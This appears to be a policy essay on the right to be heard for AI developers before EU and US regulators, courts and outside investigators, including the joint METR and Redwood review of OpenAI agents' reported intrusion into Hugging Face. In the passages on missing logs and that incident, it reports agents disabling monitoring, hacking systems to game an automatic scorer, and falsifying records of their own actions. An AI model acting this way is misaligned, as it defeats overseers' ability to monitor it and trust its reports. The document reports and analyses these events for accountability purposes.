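|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint came after a fixed 30-day limit that applies to everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| The developer never built any logging | 30% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Automatic deletion continued after the complaint | 60% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Someone deleted this run's log after the complaint | 20% | 0.5% | 0.91 |

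An agent can also cause a gap in the records. Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A log missing for this reason is good evidence that the company had poor control over its agent, but very weak evidence that the company is hiding something.

Calling a missing log a design defect creates another problem, because a defect normally has to cause the harm. The lack of a log did not make Heyneman's agent agree to a sponsorship, although someone watching a live log might have stopped it. A much more plausible defect is that the software let the agent make large financial commitments without asking him. Yao proposes a mandatory confirmation step for such actions, and an expert could check the product for one even if there were no record of that night.

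A law that sets a minimum retention period would encourage companies to keep logs more directly than an adverse inference from missing logs would. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act generally requires providers to keep those systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. If a log disappears during that period, the company should have to explain why, and a court could reasonably draw an adverse inference if the company deleted the log knowingly or can't give a credible explanation. The court should infer nothing if the company deleted the log after that period and before it had any reason to expect a complaint.

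Where no law sets how long a company must keep records, a court could ask whether the company's own limit was reasonable for what the agent can do. Thirty days may be enough for a tool that reformats spreadsheets, but it is hard to defend for an agent that can sign contracts, because the user may not learn of a contract until the invoice arrives.

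## The right to be heard in regulatory and court proceedings

The right to be heard is the accused party's right to know the case against it and answer it before an adverse decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees this in dealings with EU institutions, and American courts derive it mainly from the Constitution's requirement of due process. A court should therefore let a company explain a missing log before holding the gap against it. The company's answer also helps the court, because a developer often has the only records of why its model did something.

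### What the right includes

A developer can't answer a regulator's claim that its AI agent "handles customer data unsafely", because the claim might refer to a single upload, a policy on storing chats or a weak filter. The developer needs to know the model version, the date, the act and the rule it is accused of breaking. Otherwise, it might spend weeks proving that it built no hidden mechanism, and the regulator might then fine it for neglecting its training environments.

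The developer also needs access to the evidence. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases knew what they were accused of but couldn't rebut it without the error logs. Access should include material the regulator doesn't rely on. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, the records of the other 9,999 may help the developer's case more than that run damages it.

A developer may need weeks to search its logs or run enough tests to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. If it has only two days to answer, it will probably rely on what its engineers remember, and a hasty mistake may later look like a lie. But if the model is dangerous, every extra week leaves people exposed to it.

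An official who has already decided can give a developer every opportunity to respond and still ignore the response. Outsiders can rarely detect this, which is partly why officials should have to explain their decisions in writing. If the developer argued that somebody else had modified its model, and the decision never mentions the argument, a court has grounds to suspect that nobody considered it. Other developers can also learn from the written reasons what they have to do differently.

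A court can correct mistakes that remain after these stages, but only if the judges can examine the facts and rule in time, since a developer that wins after four years may never get its customers back.

### A model provider before the European Commission

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for overseeing general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, mostly through its AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission evaluates these models and how it must treat a provider it may fine.

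Suppose a small software company has built a product on a large provider's closed model. The company complains to the Commission that the provider never tested whether the model uploads files without permission. The table shows the stages the provider could go through. "IR" means the implementing regulation.

| Stage | Rule | The provider's position | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | AI Act, Art. 91 | Must supply documents and information | Deadline in the request |
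| Model evaluation | AI Act, Art. 92; IR, Arts. 2–4 | Must give access to the model and may object to the experts | Deadline in the access decision |
| Opening of proceedings | IR, Art. 5 | Can't see the file yet | None |
| Preliminary findings | AI Act, Art. 101(2) | Learns the Commission's case | None on their length |
| Access to the file | IR, Art. 8 | Sees some documents itself and others only through outside advisers | Advisers have one week to request more |
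| Written observations | IR, Art. 7 and Annex | May answer and submit evidence | At least 21 days, at most 50 pages |
| Confidentiality dispute | IR, Art. 9 | May object to the disclosure of its secrets | One week to object |
| Decision | AI Act, Art. 101; IR, Art. 10 | May have to pay a fine | Five years from the conduct, restarting with each investigative step, usually up to ten |
| Court review | AI Act, Art. 101(5) | May ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine | Two months to sue, under the EU treaties |

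#### The first information requests

The European Commission often begins with informal technical discussions with providers, which it describes as a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. If these don't produce what it needs, it can send a formal request. Under the consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. It doesn't have to state a suspicion, so the provider in the example might receive questions about its testing without learning that anyone had complained.

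The first such requests went out in August 2026, almost certainly on the 24th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) both give that date, and Mätzler's firm is in a good position to know because it represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first requests, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

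In some requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

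The legal form of the requests is less clear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls information requests under the Act legally binding. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes the same distinction for certain AI systems. But Article 91, which covers models, provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

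The requests therefore appear to have been binding, despite their title. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. This seems to describe how the Commission plans to proceed, since the Act doesn't require a second request. A provider fined for ignoring only the first request could still reasonably argue that the word "simple" was misleading.

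#### Evaluation and opening

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate models for systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The access request must state its purpose and reasons, so the provider learns a little more about the Commission's concerns.

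Access under Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation can include the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can hire independent experts for the work, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, and even then it does not have to.

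The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wanted stricter rules on experts. Uuk (2026) noted in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the March draft didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The Commission included this requirement in the final text but did not adopt the institute's proposed 12-month ban on joining a model provider after an appointment. Such a ban would help accused providers as well as the public, since an expert hoping for a job at a competitor has a reason to be harsh.

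The Commission may then open proceedings that can end in a fine. The regulation doesn't specify what the Commission must tell the provider at this point, and the provider can't see the file until it receives preliminary findings. The delay is defensible because a provider that knew exactly what the Commission suspected could adjust a closed model or prepare its witnesses before the investigators had finished. But it also means the provider may spend months under investigation without being able to correct a simple mistake, such as a test of the wrong version.

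If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. The software company that complained has a right to comment before the decision is issued.

#### Answering the preliminary findings

The preliminary findings are the provider's main notice of the case against it. They might include an allegation that the provider negligently failed to test for unauthorised uploads before a particular release. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond. Its response can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, about the length of a short book, excluding purely evidential annexes.

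The deadline is likely to cause more trouble than the page limit. Suppose the findings arrive on day 0, the response is due on day 21, and the provider's outside experts get the full file on day 10. The experts then have a week to request versions of documents that they can show the provider. If they use the whole week, the provider's engineers have only four days to study those versions. The provider can ask for more time, and the Commission must take the right to be heard into account when it sets deadlines, but it doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. It would be better to start the 21 days when the outside experts get the file.

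The regulation provides only for written observations, whereas a company in an EU competition case can also ask for an oral hearing, run by a hearing officer from outside the investigating team. The Commission justifies the written procedure as a way to reconcile efficiency with the right to be heard. That is reasonable when the dispute is about documents, but when it is about a test, the provider loses the chance to ask an expert in person why the test used a particular prompt or how many runs produced nothing. Written questions are a poor substitute because the Commission has no stated duty to answer them.

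#### Decision and review

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €6 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Independent review is especially important because the Commission investigates, accuses and decides. The EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, meaning they can replace the Commission's amount with a lower or higher one, so an appeal carries some risk.

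A provider may also win in court because the Commission withheld evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a competition case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company denied a document that might have cleared it has to show only that the document could have helped its defence, not that it would have changed the result. The courts would probably apply the same approach to AI fines, which gives the Commission a good reason to keep and disclose test runs that showed no misbehaviour.

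### Whether documentation duties shift the burden of proof

Under the AI Act, model providers must document how they train and test their models, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. If the Commission can request this documentation, the provider might seem to have to prove its innocence. No court appears to have ruled on this under the Act yet.

Suppose the law requires the provider in the example to document its tests for unauthorised uploads, and the provider has no record of any. The Commission can then easily prove a breach of the duty to document. The missing record is also fairly good evidence that no test took place, since testing normally leaves files behind. But failing to document and failing to test are separate breaches, and a provider that ran the tests and lost the report deserves a smaller penalty than one that never ran them.

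If the report covers only 200 runs, the Commission has to show that 200 was too few for this model. If the report is thorough but the model still uploads a file, the upload doesn't prove negligent testing, because even good tests miss rare failures. The duty to document makes the Commission's evidence much easier to collect in each case, but the provider should still win if the evidence leaves negligence unresolved.

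EU courts already let the burden of production shift during a case. In *Aalborg Portland*, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence may require the other side to give an explanation, and that the burden of proof may be met if it gives none. If a trace showed repeated uploads and the provider said nothing about its testing, a court could find the burden met in the same way.

The strongest argument for a real shift comes from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Providers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that follow neither a code nor a European standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Read literally, this requires these providers to persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

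That reading makes sense during supervision, when the Commission is deciding whether to ask for changes. It is less convincing as a rule for fines, where the provider should probably get the benefit of the doubt, as in competition cases. A non-signatory should have to explain its methods and produce the records. If its explanation is plausible and the Commission can't show that the methods were inadequate, the Commission shouldn't fine it on that ground.

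### The autumn draft for AI systems

The implementing regulation covers models, but people mostly use systems built from them, such as chatbots and search assistants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 put some of these systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, including those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large platforms or search engines.

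The amended text published on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the AI Office stronger powers here than it has for models. It can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to preserve data. Its preliminary findings must also explain what measures it is considering, which Article 101 doesn't expressly require for models. Knowing this makes it easier for a provider to offer binding commitments. The office must also publish its final decisions, which the regulation on models doesn't require.

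On 12 October 2026, the Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a ten-page text open for comment until 9 November, with adoption planned by the end of the year. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The regulation on models gives a non-exhaustive list of four such steps.

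Rijo reports that in proceedings about AI systems, companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. In proceedings about models, the provider itself also gets a redacted copy of every document mentioned in the preliminary findings. Not providing these copies in system cases would be a serious loss, because the people who built a system are usually the best at spotting errors in evidence about it. The amended Act calls for "negotiated disclosure", in which the company and the office try to agree on terms, and the office decides if they can't. A company could ask during the negotiation for copies its engineers can read.

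The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, broadly supports the safeguards for access to the file and the limitation periods. It also asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. Protecting these outsiders could conflict with the accused company's access to the file if the company needs to know who they are.

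### A civil lawsuit and a Wells notice in the United States

A provider gets the evidence much earlier in an American civil case than in the EU procedure. If a customer sues in federal court because the provider's model uploaded the customer's files, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and any allegation of fraud must describe the circumstances in detail. The provider usually has 21 days after service to answer or ask the judge to dismiss the case. This time limit resembles the EU's, but at this stage the provider only has to admit or deny each allegation and state its defences, without presenting its evidence.

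In discovery, the next stage, the customer can demand the provider's test reports, and the provider can demand the customer's full logs, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. Each side can question the other's witnesses under oath before trial. A judge can restrict trade secrets to outside lawyers and experts, so American developers face some of the same confidentiality problems as European ones. The process can take years and cost millions of dollars, which may force a small developer to settle a claim it could have defeated.

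The provider can also challenge the customer's expert before a jury hears the testimony. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to check whether an expert's methods are reliable, for example by asking whether anyone has tested them and how often they produce errors. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the methods are more likely than not to be reliable.

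An expert who used Cohere's completions to estimate how often Qwen3.8 starts an upload unprompted would probably fail this check, because each completion began with a half-written command. The judge might still let the expert testify that the model can produce Alibaba addresses. If the customer has no other evidence of the cause, excluding the expert could end the case before trial. At trial, the provider can cross-examine the remaining witnesses before a judge or jury that played no part in the investigation. California's suit against OpenAI will follow state rules, which are broadly similar.

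The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, often hears from a company before suing it. When SEC staff plan to recommend a case, they usually send the company a Wells notice, which identifies the likely charges. The company can reply with arguments for dropping them. If the SEC suspected a listed AI developer of misleading investors by saying that its agents never acted without permission, the developer could use its reply to explain the statement before the accusation became public in court.

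In October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that companies should have at least four weeks to reply to a Wells notice, a week more than the EU minimum. But a company has no legal right to receive the notice or to see the investigative file, and the SEC can use its reply against it. These weaknesses are easier to accept because the SEC must still prove a contested case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud is entitled to a jury trial. In the EU, a provider answering the European Commission's preliminary findings is addressing the body that would impose any fine, so it needs the file before it answers.

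A regulator that enforces its rules mainly through lawsuits could usefully copy the Wells notice for AI cases. It is an easy way to find out whether a test used the wrong model version or the developer has already fixed the problem. It works less well when the model may cause serious harm within days.

### Restricting a model before hearing its developer

The European Commission can act before it hears a provider's full defence. Article 5(3) of the Commission's regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence appears, at first sight, to show a breach.

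Article 5(3) doesn't mention a hearing, but Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs product inspections, normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. The authority must also state the exact grounds for its decision. The AI Act applies these rights to model providers in a provision reproduced in Prighter's *Article 94*.

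A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but its rules on model providers don't separately mention interim measures. The provider could argue that a procedural regulation can't create a new power. The Commission would probably reply that it is only setting procedures for a power the Act already gives it. That seems the better argument if the measure resembles one the Act lists, and weaker otherwise.

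#### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The US Supreme Court set its test for how much procedure a person should get, and when, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he had an oral hearing. The court weighed three things: how much the decision hurts the person, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. It ruled against Eldridge, partly because he could respond in writing before the benefits stopped and could recover the missed payments if he later won.

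The test doesn't bind the European Commission, but the same factors are useful for deciding when to restrict a model. The harm to a provider can be severe and hard to reverse, since later compensation won't necessarily bring back customers who have moved to a competitor. Businesses that built products on the model may also suffer, even though they did nothing wrong and the Commission may never hear from them.

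The likelihood of a mistake depends on the evidence. A single trace from a competitor is much weaker evidence than a victim's server logs that match the provider's own. A hearing is most valuable when the provider can quickly check something the regulator can't, such as whether the traffic came from its servers. Even a regulator with only two days can phone the provider and ask it to check.

The public interest in acting quickly is greatest when harm is continuing and the restriction would stop it. If agents are attacking outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, an authority should be able to order the developer to disconnect them immediately and hear the developer's response afterwards. The authority should start with the narrowest order that would work. Cutting the agents' internet access might be enough, and would keep the chatbot working for other customers.

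An order blocking further downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be much harder to justify on Cohere's evidence alone. The alleged behaviour was very rare, its cause was unclear and the order could not affect copies already downloaded. A public warning to block unapproved connections would reach the people running those copies, so a regulator could issue one immediately and hear Alibaba before doing more. A late technical document would be an even weaker reason to impose a restriction without a hearing, unless the missing information concerned an immediate danger.

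#### How soon to review a restriction

Prompt review reduces the cost of acting too soon. Suppose a restriction costs an innocent provider and its customers €2 million a day, and the accusation has a 60% chance of being false. The expected cost of a wrongful restriction is €72 million (0.6 × €2 million × 60) if review takes 60 days, and €16.8 million if it takes 14. These figures assume that reviewers catch the mistake, which they won't do reliably unless the provider gets the evidence first.

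American cases have differed on how soon a hearing must follow a suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days because his horse tested positive for a drug. The state presumed that he had either drugged the horse or failed to protect it, unless he could show otherwise. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, but held that it had to guarantee a prompt one afterwards. His position resembles that of a developer who must answer for a test result it can't immediately explain. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already found reason to charge him with a crime.

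Ninety days is too long for a model that a regulator has restricted based on its own tests. A better comparison is a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. It normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for another 14 days without the other side's consent.

EU law requires that review take place "promptly" but sets no deadline in days, and Article 5(3) sets no end date for interim measures. The Commission could fill this gap by making each order expire after 14 days unless it has heard the provider and issued a new, reasoned decision. It should give the provider the relevant traces when it makes the order. At the review, the Commission should have to justify continuing the restriction, and if it has had time to run proper tests, a prima facie finding should no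 longer be enough.

Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after opening proceedings as well as before, and called limiting them to the earlier period arbitrary. The criticism is fair, since a danger may emerge halfway through an investigation. The Commission kept the limit, although it can still use its general power to request a restriction. If it extends interim measures to the period after proceedings open, a fixed expiry date will matter even more, because investigations can last for years.

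### When the evidence is secret

Some evidence in an AI case has to stay confidential. It may include a competitor's test methods or customer data in a victim's logs, and a provider that sees the regulator's tests could train its next model to pass them. But a provider can't rebut a trace unless its engineers can see it.

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation, the unredacted file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. These advisers can't be employees of the provider, and they may not reveal the file's contents to anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would do more harm than good. It can also provide redacted versions instead of full ones to avoid disproportionate delay or work.

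Suppose an outside expert reads a trace of an unauthorised upload and notices an unfamiliar setting. An engineer at the provider might know immediately that the setting disables a safeguard and that no customer can use it. The expert can't show the engineer the trace, and may not realise the setting is worth asking about. A request for a version the engineer can read succeeds only in exceptional cases, where the document is "indispensable" to the right to be heard.

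British courts have dealt with a harsher version of this problem in terrorism cases, where a security-cleared lawyer sees secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the accused afterwards. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which severely restricted their movements and contacts, must know enough about the allegations to give that lawyer effective instructions. A company facing a fine has a weaker claim than a person facing such restrictions, but an outside expert can likewise do little to defend it without useful information from its engineers.

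This is more serious because the Commission can require the provider to disable any logs that would record the Commission's tests during an evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a provider could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model to them. The precaution is sensible, but it removes the advantage that the developer of a closed model usually has over its accuser. The Commission may then hold the only complete record of what the model did.

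Article 8 excludes the Commission's internal documents from the file, and it's unclear whether raw test records would count as internal. They should not, because they are evidence about the model, unlike an official's notes on how to interpret them. The provider's outside experts need every run, including the clean ones, to check a claimed failure rate. For any run on which the Commission bases a finding, the provider's engineers need the prompt, the model version, the settings and the output. Access to the remaining tests can be limited to the outside experts so that the Commission can reuse them. If the Commission can't reveal a prompt to the engineers, it should base the finding on a different test.

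A small company that depends on a provider's model may fear higher prices or worse access if it complains. Uuk therefore asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential unless it gave reasons for disclosing them. The final regulation protects "other confidential information" but doesn't mention complainants' identities. It also provides that anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may give others access to them under Article 8.

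Whether the provider needs the complainant's name depends on the allegation. If the Commission can reproduce the upload with its own account, the provider can answer the test result without knowing who complained. If the allegation concerns one upload from the complainant's account, the provider can't find it in its logs without knowing whose account it was. The Commission would then have to disclose the name, at least to the outside advisers, or leave that upload out of its findings.

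## Answering an allegation made in a report or in public

A research group that publishes a finding about a model can't fine the developer, so it usually owes the developer none of the formal rights that apply before a regulator. But the finding may cost the developer more than a fine would. Suppose a business can switch to a similar model for €1,000, and a leak of its files would cost €100,000. It should switch once a leak seems more than 1% likely. A report of "some evidence, low confidence" could therefore drive away most of a developer's customers, and few will switch back if the finding turns out to be wrong.

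In *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), the English Court of Appeal held that government inspectors investigating a company run by the publisher Robert Maxwell had to act fairly. The inspectors could not punish anyone, but their report could ruin careers, so the court required them to tell people in outline what the accusations were and let them answer. Maxwell later sued over the inspectors' conclusions and lost, as the court didn't think they needed to show him their provisional criticisms first. British inquiries began doing so anyway, and people still call the practice "Maxwellisation".

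As in proceedings before a regulator, a fair chance to reply requires specific notice, enough time and an investigator with an open mind. The reply should also appear next to the criticism. These protections do not give the developer a veto over publication.

### Four existing procedures

| Procedure | Who sees what before publication | Time to respond | Who decides | Is disagreement published? |
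|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK inquiry warning letter | The person criticised sees the criticism and the facts behind it, but not the draft report | A "reasonable opportunity" | The inquiry panel | Not automatically |
| Air-accident report under ICAO Annex 13 | The other countries involved see the whole draft | 60 days, or longer by agreement | The investigating country | Yes, if the objecting country asks |
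| US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Participating companies check the facts but don't see the draft analysis | Set case by case | The Board's members, by vote | Yes, in a public file |
| CVE software-vulnerability catalogue | The vendor may see nothing | None guaranteed, but it can object at any time afterwards | The organisation that issued the entry, then those above it | Yes, as a "disputed" label |

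Under the UK's Inquiry Rules 2006, a panel can't include any explicit or significant criticism of a person in its report unless its chair has first sent that person a warning letter. The letter must set out the criticism and the supporting facts, and refer to the evidence. Because recipients don't see the rest of the report, they can't lobby to change it. The weakness is that the rules set no fixed deadline for replies. The Iraq Inquiry wasn't bound by these rules but used a similar process. It was still waiting for replies in the summer of 2015 and published its report a year later.

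Under Annex 13 of the main international treaty on civil aviation, the country investigating a crash sends its draft report to the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. The airline and manufacturer can usually comment through their governments. If another country comments within 60 days, the investigating country must either include the substance of the comments in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, append them. The investigating country can issue urgent safety recommendations at any stage without waiting for the final report.

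This procedure depends on the investigating country's cooperation. When Ethiopia published its report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the NTSB complained that the report linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments instead of appending the final one. The NTSB then published the comments itself, so readers could see that it disagreed with the report about the crew's performance and the cause of a sensor failure.

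The NTSB makes airlines, manufacturers and other organisations "parties" to its investigations if they can supply technical experts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties' engineers help to collect evidence and check the factual record, and each party can then submit its own proposed findings. The Board's staff write the analysis without them. A party that thinks the Board got the cause wrong can later ask it to reconsider, for example because of new evidence. Congress has barred the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute every sentence.

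The party system gives investigators expertise they would otherwise lack, but it also lets companies learn a lot about a case in which they may be sued. RAND researchers warned about this conflict of interest in 2000. The Board can discipline a party, as it did in 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had shared some of it with journalists.

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number. Several hundred organisations can issue entries, including many software vendors for their own products. If an outsider issues the entry, the vendor may not hear of it until it appears. The vendor can ask the issuer to correct, label or withdraw the entry, and can appeal to the organisation that supervises the issuer.

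In August 2023, an old bug in curl, the file-transfer tool, was added to a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US government's vulnerability database rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that it wasn't a security flaw. The database cut the rating to 3.3, and the catalogue kept the entry but marked it as disputed. Marking an entry this way is a quick and easy way to publish a disagreement, but by then anyone whose software sorted flaws by severity could already have treated the bug as an emergency.

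Annex 13 seems the best precedent for AI findings, because the accused sees the whole argument, has a known deadline and can have an objection printed with the report. Its sixty-day deadline is probably too long for a model that a developer may replace within months.

### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In an update eight days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research were helping with an outside assessment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR, so the two organisations produced one joint report.

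OpenAI invited the researchers, chose the dates they could cover and agreed the questions with them. It paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not study how training produced the behaviour. An adjudicator would need to know most of this to decide whether OpenAI was at fault, which is the issue in California's later lawsuit. The joint report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI should have done.

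#### Access and its limits

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack from a message board the agents had used and looked for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

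OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in their data. They also learned on this visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions. They would have missed this if they had published after the first visit.

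Wijk and colleagues still had to trust OpenAI on some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw nothing to contradict this. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

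The transcripts were so long that the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed several errors in its work and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

#### OpenAI's review of the drafts

OpenAI received the first draft on the evening of 1 August and commented the next day. It took about five days to comment on the second draft, a day on the third and three on the last. It corrected facts and found more data, which made the report much better. It also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to its feedback.

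The researchers state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. One noted redaction concerns how the unreleased model was trained and used. They also admit they worried that a harsh process might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

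OpenAI had far more influence than the recipient of a British warning letter, but less time than Annex 13 allows. It also chose the scope, which a party to an NTSB investigation can't do. The researchers had to ask for records, which the NTSB can subpoena.

#### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

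The two reports emphasise different motives for the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% seemed to care most about the scorer, and 30% about the solutions and records. A model made these classifications and the researchers didn't check them closely, so OpenAI's description is incomplete rather than clearly wrong.

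The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false records of tool use in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report explains whether they do. If OpenAI had put its objection in an appendix to the joint report, the researchers could have asked which logs it meant before anyone published.

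Estimates of how many benchmark tasks were impossible also differ. The benchmark's creators put it at 30% to 40%, while OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved because a model cheated.

OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. It also says CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so some of that work may be legally privileged. Outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the work.

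OpenAI made its reply timely by publishing on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) had covered both reports by three o'clock that afternoon. A reply a week later would have missed many of the article's readers.

### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works at an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Embedding could solve the problem of incomplete evidence, but it makes the evaluator even more dependent on the company's permission.

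In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

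Anthropic announced its terms later that month. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels don't, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. These evaluators may publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has the highest level, with six employees inside the company, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

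The right to question a redaction in public improves on the Hugging Face arrangement because it makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing. However, it won't help readers judge a finding if the redacted detail is essential.

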